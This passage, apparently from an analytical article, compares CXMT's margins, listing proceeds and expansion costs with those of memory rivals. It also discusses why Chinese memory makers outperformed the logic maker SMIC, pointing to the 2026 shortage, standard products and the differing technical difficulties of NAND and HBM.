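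The boom lifted CXMT's rivals at least as much. CXMT's operating margin that quarter was about 70%, compared with 73% at SK Hynix, 81% at Samsung and 84% at Micron. Operating costs therefore took about 30% of CXMT's revenue but only 16% of Micron's. Differences in products account for some of that gap, but it is still large and will matter again when prices fall.

The shortage also removed the main threat in the scale argument. IC Insights expected the leaders to overbuild and push prices too low for newcomers to survive, but in 2026 the leaders had no spare output. Wang and colleagues expect supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by more in 2027.

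High prices also made the stock-market listings far more lucrative. CXMT set out to raise 29.5 billion yuan and raised 57.9 billion according to Nikkei Asia, or 66.6 billion according to Caixin Global. The second figure is 15% higher, which matches the extra shares that CXMT's prospectus allowed the underwriters to sell. CXMT's existing plants have a book value of roughly 750,000 yuan for each wafer of monthly capacity. At that rate, 66.6 billion yuan would pay for about 90,000 wafers a month, or one year of the expansion that Wang and colleagues expect. It would probably pay for less, because new machines cost more than used ones. CXMT's profits in the third quarter of 2026 alone were nearly as large as the listing proceeds.

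Caixin Global reports that YMTC's third phase will add 100,000 wafers a month and should start production by the end of 2026. The plans for its parent's share sale do not include this phase, so the money for it has to come from profits, loans or other investors.

The shortage can't explain what the two companies did before the middle of 2025. By then YMTC had sold its 232-layer chips and the next generation, and CXMT had launched LPDDR5 and started selling DDR5. In 2023 CXMT nearly doubled its sales volume while its average price fell by 44%. Even in December 2025 it expected to make a profit in 2026 only if prices stayed close to their September level, so it had been expanding without counting on a boom. The shortage probably does explain why CXMT can now afford several large plants at once.

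### The same causes at SMIC

State money and hired engineers may explain why YMTC, CXMT and SMIC all survived, but they can't explain why memory did better than logic. SMIC, which makes logic chips, had both and still fell further behind TSMC. The national chip fund is one of its main shareholders, and Liang Mong-song, its co-chief executive, previously worked at TSMC and Samsung.

Of the causes listed, only standard products helped memory but not logic. This explains the difference in market share well, but the difference in technology less well, because finding customers has not been SMIC's main problem in recent years. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Chinese chip designers had few alternatives to SMIC, and by 2026 fifteen of them were competing for its 7 nm capacity. SMIC could not produce enough chips, which suggests that equipment and yield were the problem.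 The need to win over designers probably mattered more before 2020, when Chinese firms could still choose TSMC.

The economic causes also do not explain the differences within memory. YMTC and CXMT both had patient state owners and standard products, yet YMTC nearly caught up on technology by 2022 while CXMT stayed five to six years behind in process node. CXMT also lags badly in HBM, even though HBM is a JEDEC standard too and CXMT makes it with the same owners and many of the same engineers. The stacked design of NAND and the difficulty of bonding HBM dies explain these differences better.
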